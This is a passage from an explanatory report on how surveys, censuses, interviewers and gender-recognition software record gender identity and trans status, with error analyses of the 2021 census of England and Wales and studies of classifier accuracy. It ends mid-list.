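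| Trans status, without the word "trans" | "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" | Yes; no, with space to write in a gender identity |
| Trans status, with the word "trans" | "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" | No; yes, with space to describe it |

Most UK surveys still use a binary question. The Government Statistical Service's *Developing sex and gender identity harmonised standards* (2026) reviewed 101 active surveys and found 71 questions on sex that offered only "female" and "male", and 13 that also offered options such as "intersex" or "non-binary". If a binary question is meant to record identity, it misclassifies every nonbinary person who answers. If it is meant to record sex at birth but its wording doesn't make that clear, it misclassifies trans people who answer with their gender.

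Adding an option to the same question gives nonbinary people an answer but can confuse other respondents. Australia's 2021 census offered "non-binary" as a third answer to a question about sex. According to SBS's *The new gender and sexuality questions you could be asked*, the Australian Bureau of Statistics later acknowledged that people had understood the idea of non-binary sex in different ways. This format also doesn't identify trans men and women who tick "man" or "woman".

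A two-step question, which asks for sex recorded at birth and then gender, can identify trans people who give their gender simply as man or woman. Holtzman and Saperstein's sample of 2,402 LGBT adults in the United States included 260 people whose answers were not those of a cisgender man or woman. Of these, 106 gave their gender as "transgender", 120 used a different term, and 34 were men or women whose gender differed from their sex recorded at birth. A gender question alone would have grouped those 34 with cisgender people. But a second question also adds another chance to make a mistake. A trans man who misreads the first item and ticks "male" will look cisgender, and a cisgender woman who clicks the wrong box on either item will look trans.

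A question on trans status is shorter, but it relies on trans people describing themselves as trans. The Government Statistical Service found that some people stop calling themselves transgender once they have a Gender Recognition Certificate. Scotland's question includes the phrase "or have a trans history", which gives them a reason to answer yes. The English and Welsh question avoids the word "trans", but it requires everyone to compare their gender identity with their registered sex, including people who have never thought about the difference.

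### The 2021 census in England and Wales

The census question was voluntary and applied to people aged 16 and over. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which ran the census, 93.46 percent of them said their gender was the same as their registered sex, 0.54 percent said it was not, and 6.00 percent did not answer. ONS counted everyone in the 0.54 percent as trans.

After the ONS published the results in January 2023, users of the data noticed that people who spoke little English were far more likely than others to be recorded as trans. Scotland's census showed almost no such pattern.

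| Main language and command of English | Trans, England and Wales | Trans, Scotland | Uncertain share of the trans answers, England and Wales | Clear trans answers as a share of everyone, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (or Welsh in Wales) | 0.42% | 0.43% | 60% | 0.17% |
| Another language, speaks English well or very well | 1.48% | 0.65% | 87% | 0.19% |
| Another language, speaks English badly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% | 90% | 0.22% |

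The last two columns depend on how ONS later sorted the answers. It treated an answer as clear if the person wrote in a term such as "non-binary" or "trans man", or a gender that differed from their answer to the census's separate question on sex. Of the people counted as trans, 32 percent gave clear answers. ONS treated the other 68 percent of answers as uncertain, because 45 percent wrote nothing in and 23 percent wrote a gender that matched their answer on sex, such as "man" after ticking "male".

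The final column multiplies the trans share by the clear share. Clear answers were about equally common at every level of English, so nearly all of the excess in the trans share among people with weak English came from uncertain answers. Trans people with weak English might be less likely to write in an answer, which would make the last figure too low. But the Scottish results also suggest that most of the excess came from people misunderstanding the question.

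An uncertain answer may still be correct. A cisgender man who ticked "male", answered "no" when asked if his gender identity matched his sex registered at birth, and wrote in "man" has probably misread the question. But a trans man who ticked "male" because he lives as a man would give the same answers. ONS linked some census forms to birth registrations and confirmed that the census had wrongly recorded some people as trans, but it could not estimate how many because of limitations in the data.

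### How small mistakes add up

A false positive is a cisgender respondent whom a survey counts as trans by mistake. The 93.46 percent who answered "yes" to the census question closely approximate the cisgender people who answered it. If 0.1 percent of a group that size had ticked "no" by mistake, they would have added about 0.09 percentage points to the trans total, or about a sixth of the measured 0.54 percent. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, false positives would make up more than a third.

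| Cisgender people who answer "no" by mistake | Percentage points added | Share of the measured trans group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 17% |
| 0.2% | 0.19 | 35% |
| 0.4% | 0.37 | 69% |

If four people in a thousand answered the question wrongly, their errors would be enough to account for all the uncertain answers. That error rate is very low by the usual standards of surveys.

Mistakes in the other direction affect the total much less. If 0.5 percent of people are trans and one in ten of them ticks "yes", the total falls by only 0.05 percentage points. To cancel out a 0.1 percent error rate among cisgender people, nearly one in five trans people would have to answer as if they were cisgender. This could happen if many of them preferred not to reveal on a household form that they are trans, so the total could be about right even though many individual answers were wrong.

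The same problem arises for any small group. The Government Statistical Service warns that if surveys ask everyone about intersex conditions, false positives may outnumber the people who have one.

### Scotland's question and results

Scotland's census defined "trans" on the form, placed the question about trans status immediately after the one on sex, and gave examples of what to write in. Perhaps as a result, only 16 percent of those who said they were trans left their status unspecified, compared with 45 percent in England and Wales. Most people whom Scotland's statisticians classified as trans men or trans women had written something that clearly meant they were.

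In Scotland, 0.44 percent of people said they were trans or had a trans history. The two censuses differed more in the composition of this group than in its share of the population.

| Share of people aged 16 and over | England and Wales | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| All trans people | 0.54% | 0.44% |
| Nonbinary | 0.06% | 0.20% |
| Trans men | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Trans women | 0.10% | 0.07% |

Nonbinary people are unlikely to be three times as common in Scotland as in England and Wales. The English and Welsh figure is probably too low, because so many people left the write-in space blank. Naming "non-binary" as an example may also have encouraged more Scots to use the term, so Scotland's 0.20 percent is not necessarily the right figure for England and Wales either.

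Scotland's question can miss people who fit the definition but don't think of themselves as trans, and the census provides no way to estimate how many people it missed. Some people wrote in "intersex". Scotland's statisticians first counted them as trans, then changed the coding after feedback, since having an intersex condition does not make someone trans.

### The dispute over the English and Welsh figures

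Michael Biggs, a sociologist at the University of Oxford, argued that the question had produced spurious data because it confused people who did not speak English well. The local results fit his argument. The highest recorded shares of trans people were in the London boroughs of Newham (1.51 percent) and Brent (1.31 percent), and more than 80 percent of the trans answers in both were uncertain. The uncertain share was far lower in Oxford and Norwich, which were also in the top ten.

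ONS at first defended its figures, mainly by arguing that one in 200 was in line with comparable surveys in the UK and abroad. It changed its approach after Scotland published its results in June 2024. On 5 September it asked the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of official statistics, to stop classing the gender identity figures as accredited official statistics. The regulator agreed a week later, and the figures became "official statistics in development".

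The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) concluded that the question "did not work as intended" and criticised ONS for focusing on defending the estimates instead of engaging with new evidence. The regulator found no evidence that interest groups had captured ONS, though it thought ONS's defensiveness had given some people that impression. It also admitted that neither it nor ONS had noticed beforehand that some groups were more likely to misunderstand the question.

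The regulator accepted part of ONS's defence. It judged that "1 in 200" was unlikely to be materially misleading as a national estimate, because other sources gave similar results, but it could not reach the same conclusion about some local figures.

Biggs was right about the question's main fault, and ONS's defence holds only for the rough total. Even for that total, agreement with other surveys is weaker support than it appears, because a census can reach the right number by counting some cisgender people as trans and missing a similar number of trans people. Among people whose main language was English, the census of England and Wales found nearly the same share of trans people as Scotland's (0.42 against 0.43 percent), yet 60 percent of the trans answers in that group were uncertain.

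### What the census can still show

In March 2025, ONS published guidance on how far people could rely on the figures. ONS tested each finding by assuming that anywhere from none to all of the uncertain answers were wrong, sometimes with higher error rates for groups more likely to misread the question. It then checked whether the finding also held among people whose main language was English, and whether Scotland's census showed the same result.

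| ONS's advice | Findings about trans people |
|---|---|
| High confidence | Rough total; age; sexual orientation; housing, health, disability and unpaid care |
| Use with caveats | Comparisons between places; country of birth; ethnic group; religion; economic activity |
| Do not use | Separate totals for trans men, trans women, nonbinary people and other identities; the link with weak English; qualifications |

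The finding that young people are more likely than old people to be trans, for example, holds under any assumption about the uncertain answers. The census counted 1.00 percent of people aged 16 to 24 as trans, compared with 0.22 percent of those aged 75 and over. If every uncertain answer were wrong, the figures would fall to 0.63 and 0.01 percent. Even if all the uncertain answers from young people were wrong and all those from old people were right, the young would still be almost three times as likely to be trans.

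In the English and Welsh census, trans people appeared more likely than others to have no qualifications, but in Scotland's census they were less likely. In England and Wales, 87 percent of the trans answers from people without qualifications were uncertain. A charity that used the English and Welsh result to plan adult education for trans people might have planned for people who were not trans.

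Reliability can also vary within a single topic, such as religion. The census counted 2.89 percent of people in the "any other religion" category as trans. ONS considers this high rate reliable because only 26 percent of those trans answers were uncertain and the same pattern appeared in Scotland. It advises against using the figures for Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs, since over 90 percent of their trans answers were uncertain.

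ONS did not publish a corrected total, because it had too little evidence about the error rate. It suggests that analysts using the findings in the middle row consider leaving out people whose main language isn't English. This removes many false positives, but it also removes immigrants who are trans, so the results no longer describe the whole population.

### Why "transgender" should not compete with "man" and "woman"

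Some errors come from the answer options, even when people understand the question. A trans woman who has to choose between "woman" and "transgender" cannot report that she is both.

*Measuring Transgender and Nonbinary Identities in Online Surveys* (Albaugh, Harell and colleagues, 2025) examines a change in how the Canadian Election Study asked about gender. In 2019, respondents could say they were trans only by choosing "Other" instead of "man" or "woman". The 2021 survey let them choose man, woman, nonbinary or another gender, then asked separately, "Are you transgender?" The share of respondents counted as neither men nor women fell from 0.8 to 0.5 percent, although more people overall said they were trans or nonbinary.

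The 2019 "Other" group was also older and more often straight than the nonbinary respondents of 2021, and rated gay men and lesbians about nine points lower on a warmth scale. Trans men and women in 2021 differed from nonbinary respondents in the same ways, which suggests that many trans men and women had been in the "Other" group two years earlier.

To estimate how many "Other" respondents were trans men or women, Albaugh and colleagues treated the missing detail as missing data and used a statistical model to predict how each respondent would have answered in 2021. The model classified about 55 percent as trans men or women, with a lower bound of 44 percent. The estimate may be somewhat too high because the model was trained on all the trans men and women in the 2021 survey, including some who would probably have ticked "man" or "woman" in 2019. Only six of the 2019 respondents had made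 their identity clear in their own words, so there was little data to check the model against. The "Other" option also explicitly mentioned trans people, which probably attracted more of them than a vaguer label would have.

Albaugh and colleagues conclude that questions should never offer "transgender" as an alternative to "man" and "woman". Holtzman and Saperstein keep it as an option because some people see it as central to their gender, and because people who choose it are still counted as trans in a two-step question.

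Offering "transgender" as an answer gives the right total but loses information about who is in it. If someone recorded as female at birth answers "transgender", an analyst cannot tell whether that person is a trans man or nonbinary. A researcher studying how men and women vote would have to leave that person out or guess their gender. The separate Canadian question avoids this problem, as would letting people tick more than one answer. The separate question is the better choice unless a researcher has to match an older survey.

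The Canadian results also support offering "nonbinary" by name. After sorting the written answers, the researchers counted 99 people in 2021 as neither men nor women, and 90 of them had selected "nonbinary". Researchers still have to read what people write under "another gender". Of 33 such answers, 14 were "male", "female" or an equivalent, sometimes with a complaint about political correctness. Nine named another identity, such as "agender", and ten were unusable. Counting all 33 people as nonbinary would have misclassified more of them than it classified correctly.

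### Experiments on the two-step question

In May 2023, Holtzman and Saperstein tested several versions of the two-step question on their LGBT sample and on 1,491 adults chosen to resemble the general US population. They assigned the versions at random, so differences between groups given different versions should come from the format or from chance.

One experiment compared "woman" and "man" with "female" and "male" as answers to the question about current gender. The National Academies panel had recommended "female" and "male", but said it had no direct evidence for this. In the LGBT sample, 6 percent of people who saw "female" and "male" chose to use a different term, compared with 4 percent of those who saw "woman" and "man". When everyone could correct their answers, nine people who had seen "female" and "male" changed their gender answer, compared with two who had seen "woman" and "man".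 Both differences would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03), but eleven corrections are very limited evidence. Some trans women may be happy to call themselves women but hesitate to choose "female".

In the general sample, the wording made no clear difference. The "woman" and "man" version got ten write-ins and the "female" and "male" version got five, a difference in the opposite direction. Holtzman and Saperstein recommend "woman" and "man", but advise anyone surveying more than about 12,000 people from the general population to test the wording first.

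A second experiment put the two questions either on one page or on separate pages. People made more mistakes when both were on one page, although earlier researchers had suspected that seeing them together would help trans people understand them better. In the LGBT sample, fourteen people changed an answer after seeing both questions on one page, compared with six who saw them separately, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). In the general sample, all eight people who asked for a correction had seen both questions together (p = 0.01). Separate pages may reduce mistakes by slowing people down.

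The Canadian Election Study kept its questions about gender and being trans on one page so that trans men and women would know, before choosing a gender, that they could also say they were trans. Nobody has tested whether that benefit outweighs the extra accidental errors. A sentence telling people that a question about being trans comes next might provide the same benefit without those errors.

The order of the answers had no detectable effect in either sample.

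#### Asking people to confirm their answers

Some large US surveys ask people to confirm their answers, but only if the answers suggest that the person is trans. Holtzman and Saperstein asked everyone. In the LGBT sample, 44 people said that something was wrong, but more than half of them then repeated at least one answer they had called incorrect. As many people moved from trans to cisgender as moved the other way, so the corrections did not change the total for either group.

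Holtzman and Saperstein are wary of questions that ask respondents to confirm their answers. Trans people may take them to mean "are you sure you want to identify as transgender?", and several cisgender respondents also found them annoying or strange.

Holtzman and Saperstein's general sample gives more reason to ask respondents to confirm their answers than the two acknowledge. Six of the eight people who asked for corrections had first given answers that would have counted them as trans, and no correction moved anyone into the trans count. Six out of 1,491 is 0.4 percent, the same error rate that would explain every uncertain answer in the English and Welsh census. The figure is rough because the numbers are so small, but it shows that clicking the wrong box can distort the count as much as misunderstanding the question. For a large official survey, checking the answers seems worth the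 annoyance. Holtzman and Saperstein suggest asking a random selection of both trans and cisgender respondents to confirm, which would measure errors in both directions without singling anyone out.

### Whether inclusive questions put people off

Researchers sometimes keep a binary question because they fear that offering other answers will offend people or make them abandon the survey. *The Case for Non-Binary Gender Questions in Surveys* (Medeiros, Forest and Öhberg, 2019) reports an experiment run in 2016 and early 2017 with about 1,000 people each in the United States and Canada and 1,200 in Sweden. Some respondents were offered only "male" and "female", while the rest were also offered "other". All of them then rated the whole survey from very bad to very good.

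Average ratings did not clearly differ between the two versions in any of the three countries. Among Americans who planned to vote for a minor party, and among supporters of Sweden's Feminist Initiative, those who saw the third option gave higher ratings. The researchers compared many groups, so one or both of these differences may be due to chance. The experiment is ten years old, and gender has become a more divisive political subject since then. The gender question came second to last, so the experiment could not test whether people would abandon a survey that opened with it.

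In *Measuring Gender in Comparative Survey Research*, Castorena, Rau and colleagues (2025) studied face-to-face interviews in Latin America and the Caribbean, where interviewers had usually recorded a person's gender from appearance. In a first trial in Guatemala, the interviewer asked people to "tell me your gender", and eight out of twenty reacted with discomfort, laughter or surprise, or worried about how others would take it. Asking people to "confirm your gender" was better received, though three out of ten still showed discomfort.

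To test whether the question drove people away, the researchers then placed the second version at either the beginning or the end of national surveys in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, El Salvador and Honduras. People who heard it first were no more likely to stop early or skip later questions, even in El Salvador and Honduras, where attitudes to gay and trans people are much more conservative. Castorena and colleagues warn against assuming the same in places where revealing one's gender identity could be dangerous.

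Across 22 countries, 1.4 percent of people did not answer the gender question, while interviewers had got wrong or could not judge the gender of 0.6 percent. Asking therefore left more values missing than it corrected. But it was the only way to find the 37 people who said they were neither men nor women. Asking has little advantage for a survey meant only to compare men and women.

The gender question affected some later answers. In Argentina, hearing it first made younger people more supportive of LGBTQ+ rights on four questions and older people less supportive. A similar gap appeared on one question each in Brazil and Chile. A survey about these issues should therefore ask for people's opinions before it asks about gender.

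Online surveys in Canada have had little trouble with gender questions. In the 2021 election study, 16 of nearly 21,000 people dropped out before completing the two gender questions, while 21 dropped out at the next question, about their province.

### How many people are trans or nonbinary

No survey can measure the size of these groups independently of its question, and the available estimates differ for several other reasons as well.

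| Survey | Whom it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census of England and Wales, 2021 | People whose gender differs from their registered sex | 0.54% |
| Scotland's census, 2022 | People who are trans or have a trans history | 0.44% |
| Canadian Election Study, 2021 | Trans or nonbinary people | About 1% |
| Holtzman and Saperstein's general US sample, 2023 | People who chose "transgender" or a different term | 1.9% |
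| Face-to-face surveys in 22 Latin American and Caribbean countries, 2023 | People who said they were neither men nor women | 0.11% |

The highest figures come from online surveys. People may be more open about their gender online than face to face with an interviewer, but those who join online panels may also differ from the rest of the population. The last row excludes trans men and women, so it isn't comparable with the others. Age also affects the figures, since a sample with many young adults will include more trans people.

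A reasonable working estimate is that around one in 200 UK adults is trans. A survey of 1,000 people would then include about five trans people, and an error rate of 0.2 percent would add two people who are not trans to that group. Careful analysis cannot make a comparison based on those seven people reliable.

### Australia's 2026 census

The Government Statistical Service found ten recent censuses that collected data on gender identity or trans status. Seven used a separate question, and three added answer options to the question on sex. Australia switched from added options to a separate question in its census of 11 August 2026.

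The new form asks for sex recorded at birth, with the answers "Male", "Female" and "Another term". For people aged 16 and over it then asks "What is Person 1's gender?", with the person's name in place of "Person 1". The Australian Bureau of Statistics explains on the form that gender means how the person currently identifies or expresses their gender, which may differ from their sex at birth. The answers are man, woman, nonbinary, another term, and "prefer not to answer". The Bureau's *Testing of questions on gender, sexual orientation and variations of sex characteristics* (2024) reports that the last option made people in trials less worried about the question.

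Statisticians can find trans people by comparing the answers about gender and registered sex, which TGV, a campaign group, calls the most accurate method for a survey of this size. Respondents don't have to decide whether the word "trans" applies to them or whether their gender and registered sex are "the same". People with weak English may so find the new Australian questions easier than the English and Welsh one, but this can't be confirmed until the results are out. The Australian Bureau of Statistics plans to publish the first figures in June 2027 (*2026 Census topics and data release plan*, 2025).

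The format still has two weak points. One person usually fills in the form for the whole household, so a parent may answer for a 17-year-old who has not come out. The Australian Bureau of Statistics also uses a statistical process to fill in sex for people who leave the question blank or choose only "Another term", according to its notes on the sex question. If "female" were filled in for a cisgender man, comparing that value with his stated gender would make him look like a trans man, so counts of trans people should exclude the filled-in values.

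The bureau dropped a proposed question about intersex conditions because many people in the trials did not understand it and the bureau's advisers feared that simpler wording would produce more wrong answers. The government cancelled the gender question in August 2024 to avoid a divisive debate, then restored it after criticism from LGBTQ+ advocates and some of its own members of parliament, according to ABC News' *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* (2026).

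### The UK's standard questions

The UK has a standard question for sex but none for gender identity. The Government Statistical Service (GSS) withdrew the draft standard for gender identity, which used the English and Welsh census wording, after the problems came to light. *Gender identity data harmonisation guidance* (GSS, 2024) provides interim guidance. According to the GSS workplan (2024, last updated in October 2026), interviews and trials for a replacement should finish in spring 2027, with publication to follow after statistical checks and approval.

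The standard for sex came out that same month and covers two measures. The first is "biological sex", meaning sex at birth, which follows the Supreme Court's reading of the Equality Act. The second is "certificated sex", which is sex at birth unless a Gender Recognition Certificate has changed it. A trans man with a certificate should answer "female" to the first question and "male" to the second. Few people outside government will know the difference, so accurate answers will depend heavily on the instructions beside each question.

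The statisticians shortened their testing because other government departments needed the standard urgently after the ruling. They did not manage to include people with weak English, people with learning difficulties, some people with intersex conditions, or migrants from countries that register births differently. They plan to finish testing with these groups in summer 2027 and publish an updated standard once it has passed review. Until then, anyone surveying many immigrants should trial the questions first, since people with weak English had the most trouble with the 2021 question.

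## Labels assigned by observers and software

When nobody asks people their gender, the label records an interviewer's or annotator's impression, or a program's prediction. Most of these labels match the person's identity, but researchers can't tell from the labels alone which ones don't.

### How people and programs make these labels

Observers may get little guidance. In the 2023 round of the European Social Survey, which compares attitudes across Europe, interviewers had to record each respondent as male or female. Their only instruction was "CODE SEX", according to a case study by the Trans Safety Network (2026).

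People who label photographs often have only the picture. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) and a third annotator labelled 1,270 members of six national parliaments using their names and titles as well as their official photos. In the paper, "female" and "male" mean that the annotators perceived the person as a woman or a man.

Automatic gender recognition uses software to assign gender labels. *Fairness Through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) describes the usual steps. The program finds and crops the face in a picture, standardises its size, angle and lighting, and converts it into numbers, such as the positions of key points around the eyes and mouth. A classifier then assigns a gender label using patterns learned from labelled photos. It is often unclear which features determine the result, but hairstyle seems to matter a great deal, even in systems meant to analyse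 only the face.

A gender classifier returns a class, often with a score between 0 and 1. In 2019, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker examined ten commercial services for *How Computers See Gender* and found that every gender classifier among them had only two classes. For one face, a service called Kairos returned scores of 0.00001 for female and 0.99999 for male. Because the two scores add up to 1, lowering one raises the other, and the classifier cannot return "neither".

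Some software returns a score with each gender label, and a dataset that stores only the label loses the score. For a photo of a young woman beside a statue, Clarifai's software returned 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. The stored label would not show that the scores were nearly equal. Three other services, including Microsoft's, gave no score for gender.

A score of 0.99 for "male" means, at best, that the photo closely resembles those that annotators called male. It is easy to misread the score as a 99 percent chance that the person identifies as a man.

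### Accuracy as agreement with annotators

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its output with annotators' labels. Suppose annotators look at photos of 100 trans men and label 70 as male and 30 as female. A classifier that matches every label will score 100 percent, although it misgenders 30 of the men. If a classifier labeled all 100 as male, it would score 70 percent, and its developer would probably treat the 30 correct labels as errors to fix.

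Checks against people's own descriptions used to be rare. In the review of gender recognition discussed earlier, Keyes also looked at 12 papers that used such software to study human behaviour, mostly on social networks. One paper compared the software's labels with Twitter biographies. The software classified 82 percent of users who described themselves with words like "mother" or "girl" as female, and 86 percent of those who used words like "dad" or "dude" as male. Some of the mismatches may come from profile pictures that showed somebody else. Another paper supported its use of the software only with the software's own average confidence, about 95 percent, which does not show whether the labels were correct.

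### What researchers found in 2018 and 2019

Keyes's main sample was 58 papers on facial recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading venues. Almost 95 percent treated gender as binary, and 72 percent treated it as unchangeable. The first figure is more reliable because a paper's labels show directly how many genders it uses. For the second, Keyes often had to infer the researchers' view from a passing remark, such as a guess that a face tagged as female was really "a man in a wig".

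*Gender Shades* changed how people test software that classifies gender from photos. Buolamwini and Gebru found that existing test sets consisted mostly of people with lighter skin, who made up 86 percent of one widely used set. They collected photos of politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden to get a better balance of skin types and of men and women. They then ran the photos through three commercial classifiers. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8 percent for men with lighter skin.

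This result doesn't depend on any theory of gender. Politicians' names and titles are public, so the labels probably match how nearly all of them describe themselves, and a classifier that mislabels a third of a group is bad by any standard. But the labels did not identify trans or nonbinary people, so the study could not show how the software treated them.

Scheuerman and colleagues tested gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 public Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags. They used only clear pictures of a single face and treated each photo's hashtag as the correct label.

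| Hashtag | Average share correct | Range across the four services |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% to 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% to 99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% to 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% to 76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows are only approximate figures for cisgender people, since trans men and women also use #man and #woman. The zeros follow from the design of the software, which had no correct label to assign. One person had written in capitals that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", and all the services classified them as female.

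The accuracy rates for trans men and women may be too low for trans people in general. A trans man whom everyone takes for a man, and who doesn't discuss his past online, is unlikely to tag his selfie #transman. People who do use the tag may be earlier in their transition, or may want to show how they are changing. The gap between the groups is so large that this selection effect probably doesn't explain all of it, but 70.5 percent is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy for trans men in general.

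Microsoft has since removed its classifier. The company announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would retire features that "purport to infer" emotional states, gender, age and other attributes from faces. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them, according to The Independent's *Microsoft retires controversial AI that can guess your emotions*.

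A product can still label people by gender after its gender classifier is withdrawn. In 2019 Google's image service had no gender classifier, but it still attached the general label "lady" to a photo of a trans man with long hair and red lipstick. Developers also depend less on dedicated classifiers now, because general-purpose models that accept images can judge whether someone looks male or female almost exactly as human viewers do.

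### How 99.4 percent accuracy can hide a complete failure

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 people, 60 are nonbinary. A binary classifier that labels all 9,940 men and women correctly is 99.4 percent accurate, even though it mislabels every nonbinary person.

Reporting accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem, because it would be 100 percent for men and women and 0 percent for nonbinary people. But a developer can do this only if the test data record who is nonbinary, and annotators' impressions don't provide that information.

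Adding a third class could make the headline figure worse. For example, a new version might recognise 54 of the 60 nonbinary people but mislabel 1 percent of the men and women, about 99 people, as nonbinary.

| Classifier | Nonbinary people labelled correctly | Men and women labelled correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0 of 60 | 9,940 of 9,940 | 99.4% |
| Three classes | 54 of 60 | about 9,841 of 9,940 | just under 99% |

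A developer who cares only about overall accuracy would keep the binary version. Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, found this attitude in 50 papers on face and gender recognition. They argue that the field's focus on accuracy and its reuse of the same binary datasets discourage researchers from considering trans and nonbinary people.

The three-class version is also seriously flawed, because only about a third of the roughly 153 people it labels nonbinary actually are. Even that result assumes that software can identify nine in ten nonbinary people from their faces, which no one has shown.

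### Interviewers who code without asking

The European Social Survey offers an unusual chance to check interviewers' labels, because its 2023 round also asked respondents whether "a man", "a woman" or "other" best described them. The Trans Safety Network, a campaign group that opposes the Sullivan review, compared the interviewers' labels with the respondents' answers. The group has an obvious interest in the result, but the data are public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

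In Germany and Iceland, the interviewers' codes matched the answers of everyone who said they were a man or a woman. In Austria, interviewers coded 6.5 percent of the women as male and 1.3 percent of the men as female. Other countries fell in between, with mismatches of 4.2 percent in Slovakia and 1.8 percent in the UK, again mostly women coded as male.

The Austrian mismatches far exceed any plausible number of trans people, so most must involve cisgender people. The Trans Safety Network concludes that interviewers often misjudge gender and tend to assume people are men. It cites an experiment in which observers correctly identified the gender of young white adults in photos about 95 percent of the time.

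A conversation offers more clues than a photo, so interviewers seem unlikely to have mistaken one woman in fifteen for a man. Interviewers in the Latin American surveys got at most 0.6 percent of people wrong. Clerical mistakes could produce the same mismatches. An interviewer might press the wrong key or confuse two household members, and if "male" came first on the screen, careless clicks would mostly affect women. The perfect match in Germany and Iceland is also ambiguous. The campaign group suspects that interviewers there quietly asked, but it has no direct evidence.

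The case study therefore shows that the coded column contains many errors in some countries, but not that interviewers caused them by misjudging people's appearance. The cause may not matter much to an analyst. The errors also matter less than the group suggests when it warns that they could eliminate or even reverse a difference between men and women. In Austria, 7.2 percent of the people coded male said they were women, and 1.2 percent of those coded female said they were men. If the miscoded people were typical of their gender, a true difference of 10 points between men and women would appear as about 9.2 points, and it would reverse only if they were very atypical.

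Nonbinary respondents fared worse because interviewers could code them only as male or female. Only 63 people across all the countries chose "other". The survey is now moving to questionnaires that people fill in themselves, which will provide half of the data in the next round and all of it in the round after that.

### Two hundred million labels for photographs

Software can label far more people than any team of annotators could. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image models. They wanted to find out how much of the models' bias comes from the training data.

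The researchers first ran software that draws a box around each person. They discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones. This left almost 200 million boxes. Three AI models then sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" (people of different genders in one box) and "unclear". The researchers picked 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models. They used most of the 100,000 to train a classifier that labelled the entire collection.

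The classifier's output matched 97.2 percent of the labels in a test set, but those labels came from the three AI models, and the selection had removed most of the pictures that the models had labeled differently. Comparisons with human labels are more informative, and they showed 95 percent agreement on one dataset and 90 percent on FACET, a benchmark for testing whether image software works equally well for different groups. In a check of 648 images, the classifier never assigned "male" where a human annotator chose "female", or the reverse. But it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the humans had chosen "unclear".

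Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to FACET's labels. Several other models' predictions also differed from 10 to 13 percent of the labels, and after looking at examples, the researchers estimated that about 10 percent of the labels were noise. Some of these are no doubt slips, but an annotator may also have honestly perceived someone differently from most viewers, and a label of perceived gender is not wrong just because it is unusual. Only the annotator could say which happened, and the person in the photo would still have to say whether either label fits.

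#### Their reasons for staying binary

Girrbach and colleagues accept that gender is not binary and that their labels contribute to the erasure of nonbinary people, but they give two reasons for using "male" and "female".

One reason for omitting a nonbinary label is that a photo shows hair, clothes and features, which lead viewers to see a man or a woman but don't reveal who is nonbinary. Guessing would mean treating an unconventional appearance as an identity. This is a good reason, but it applies equally to the labels the researchers did use, since a photo doesn't reveal who identifies as a man or a woman either. They acknowledge this and call the labels "perceived gender".

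Their other reason is that current methods rarely produce the label "nonbinary." An earlier AI model rarely described anyone that way, and human annotators used it for less than 1 percent of FACET's gender labels. But we should expect a low rate even from perfect labels, because in most surveys fewer than 1 percent of people say they are nonbinary. Labels based on appearance can't show whether the annotators picked the right people, however rare or common the label is.

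### More options for the observer

Observers may see only men and women because forms offer no other options. In *Toward Inclusive Research*, van Berlekom, Wiens and Gustafsson Sendén tested this in Stockholm with 126 faces made by blending photos of women and men in different proportions. About 100 participants each sorted all the faces. One group could choose only "woman" or "man", another could also choose "other" or "I don't know", and a third could type any answer.

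More than half of the participants given four options used "other" or "I don't know" at least once, mostly for faces near the middle of the range. Only two people in the free-text group wrote anything other than "woman" or "man". In every group, participants called most of the faces women or men.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers used sliding scales instead of categories. Some participants rated each face on one scale from woman to man, while others rated how much of a woman and how much of a man it was on two separate scales. Both groups exaggerated the difference between faces. The rating should have risen by 34 points between a blend that was one third female and one that was two thirds female, but it rose by nearly 60.

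The options on a form can therefore change some labels, but they don't stop people from seeing faces as either male or female. Free text works for people describing themselves but is of little use for describing strangers. "I don't know" is probably the most valuable addition, because it lets an annotator decline to guess. "Other" is riskier because an androgynous appearance doesn't reliably show whether someone is nonbinary. The faces in the experiment were computer blends with no identity, so choosing "other" could only mean that a face looked androgynous.

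### Why adding a third class does not make prediction acceptable

A classifier would have the same problem. If developers trained it on photos that annotators had labeled nonbinary, it would learn to detect androgyny. If they used photos of people who call themselves nonbinary, it might learn whatever hairstyles were popular among the volunteers. Either way, it would misclassify many women with short hair.

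Researchers have tried to go beyond two cisgender classes. Beretta's *Gender in Pixels* reviews 65 computer vision papers that acknowledge other genders. Some examined how changes in trans people's appearance affect gender recognition, and others tested whether the area around the eyes is a better guide than the whole face. Beretta supports more inclusive systems but finds that practical efforts remain limited and fragmented.

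Seven of the 50 papers that Thieme and colleagues read dealt with trans people. The share in the field as a whole may be lower, because the team's search terms included "trans" and "non-binary". The seven papers tended to reduce transition to hormone treatment with a clear beginning and end, and some raised the idea that people might change gender to deceive a system.

Keyes argues that better data and more classes would miss the point. The argument can be set out in three steps:

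1. A person's own knowledge, not an outsider's judgement, has the final say on their gender.
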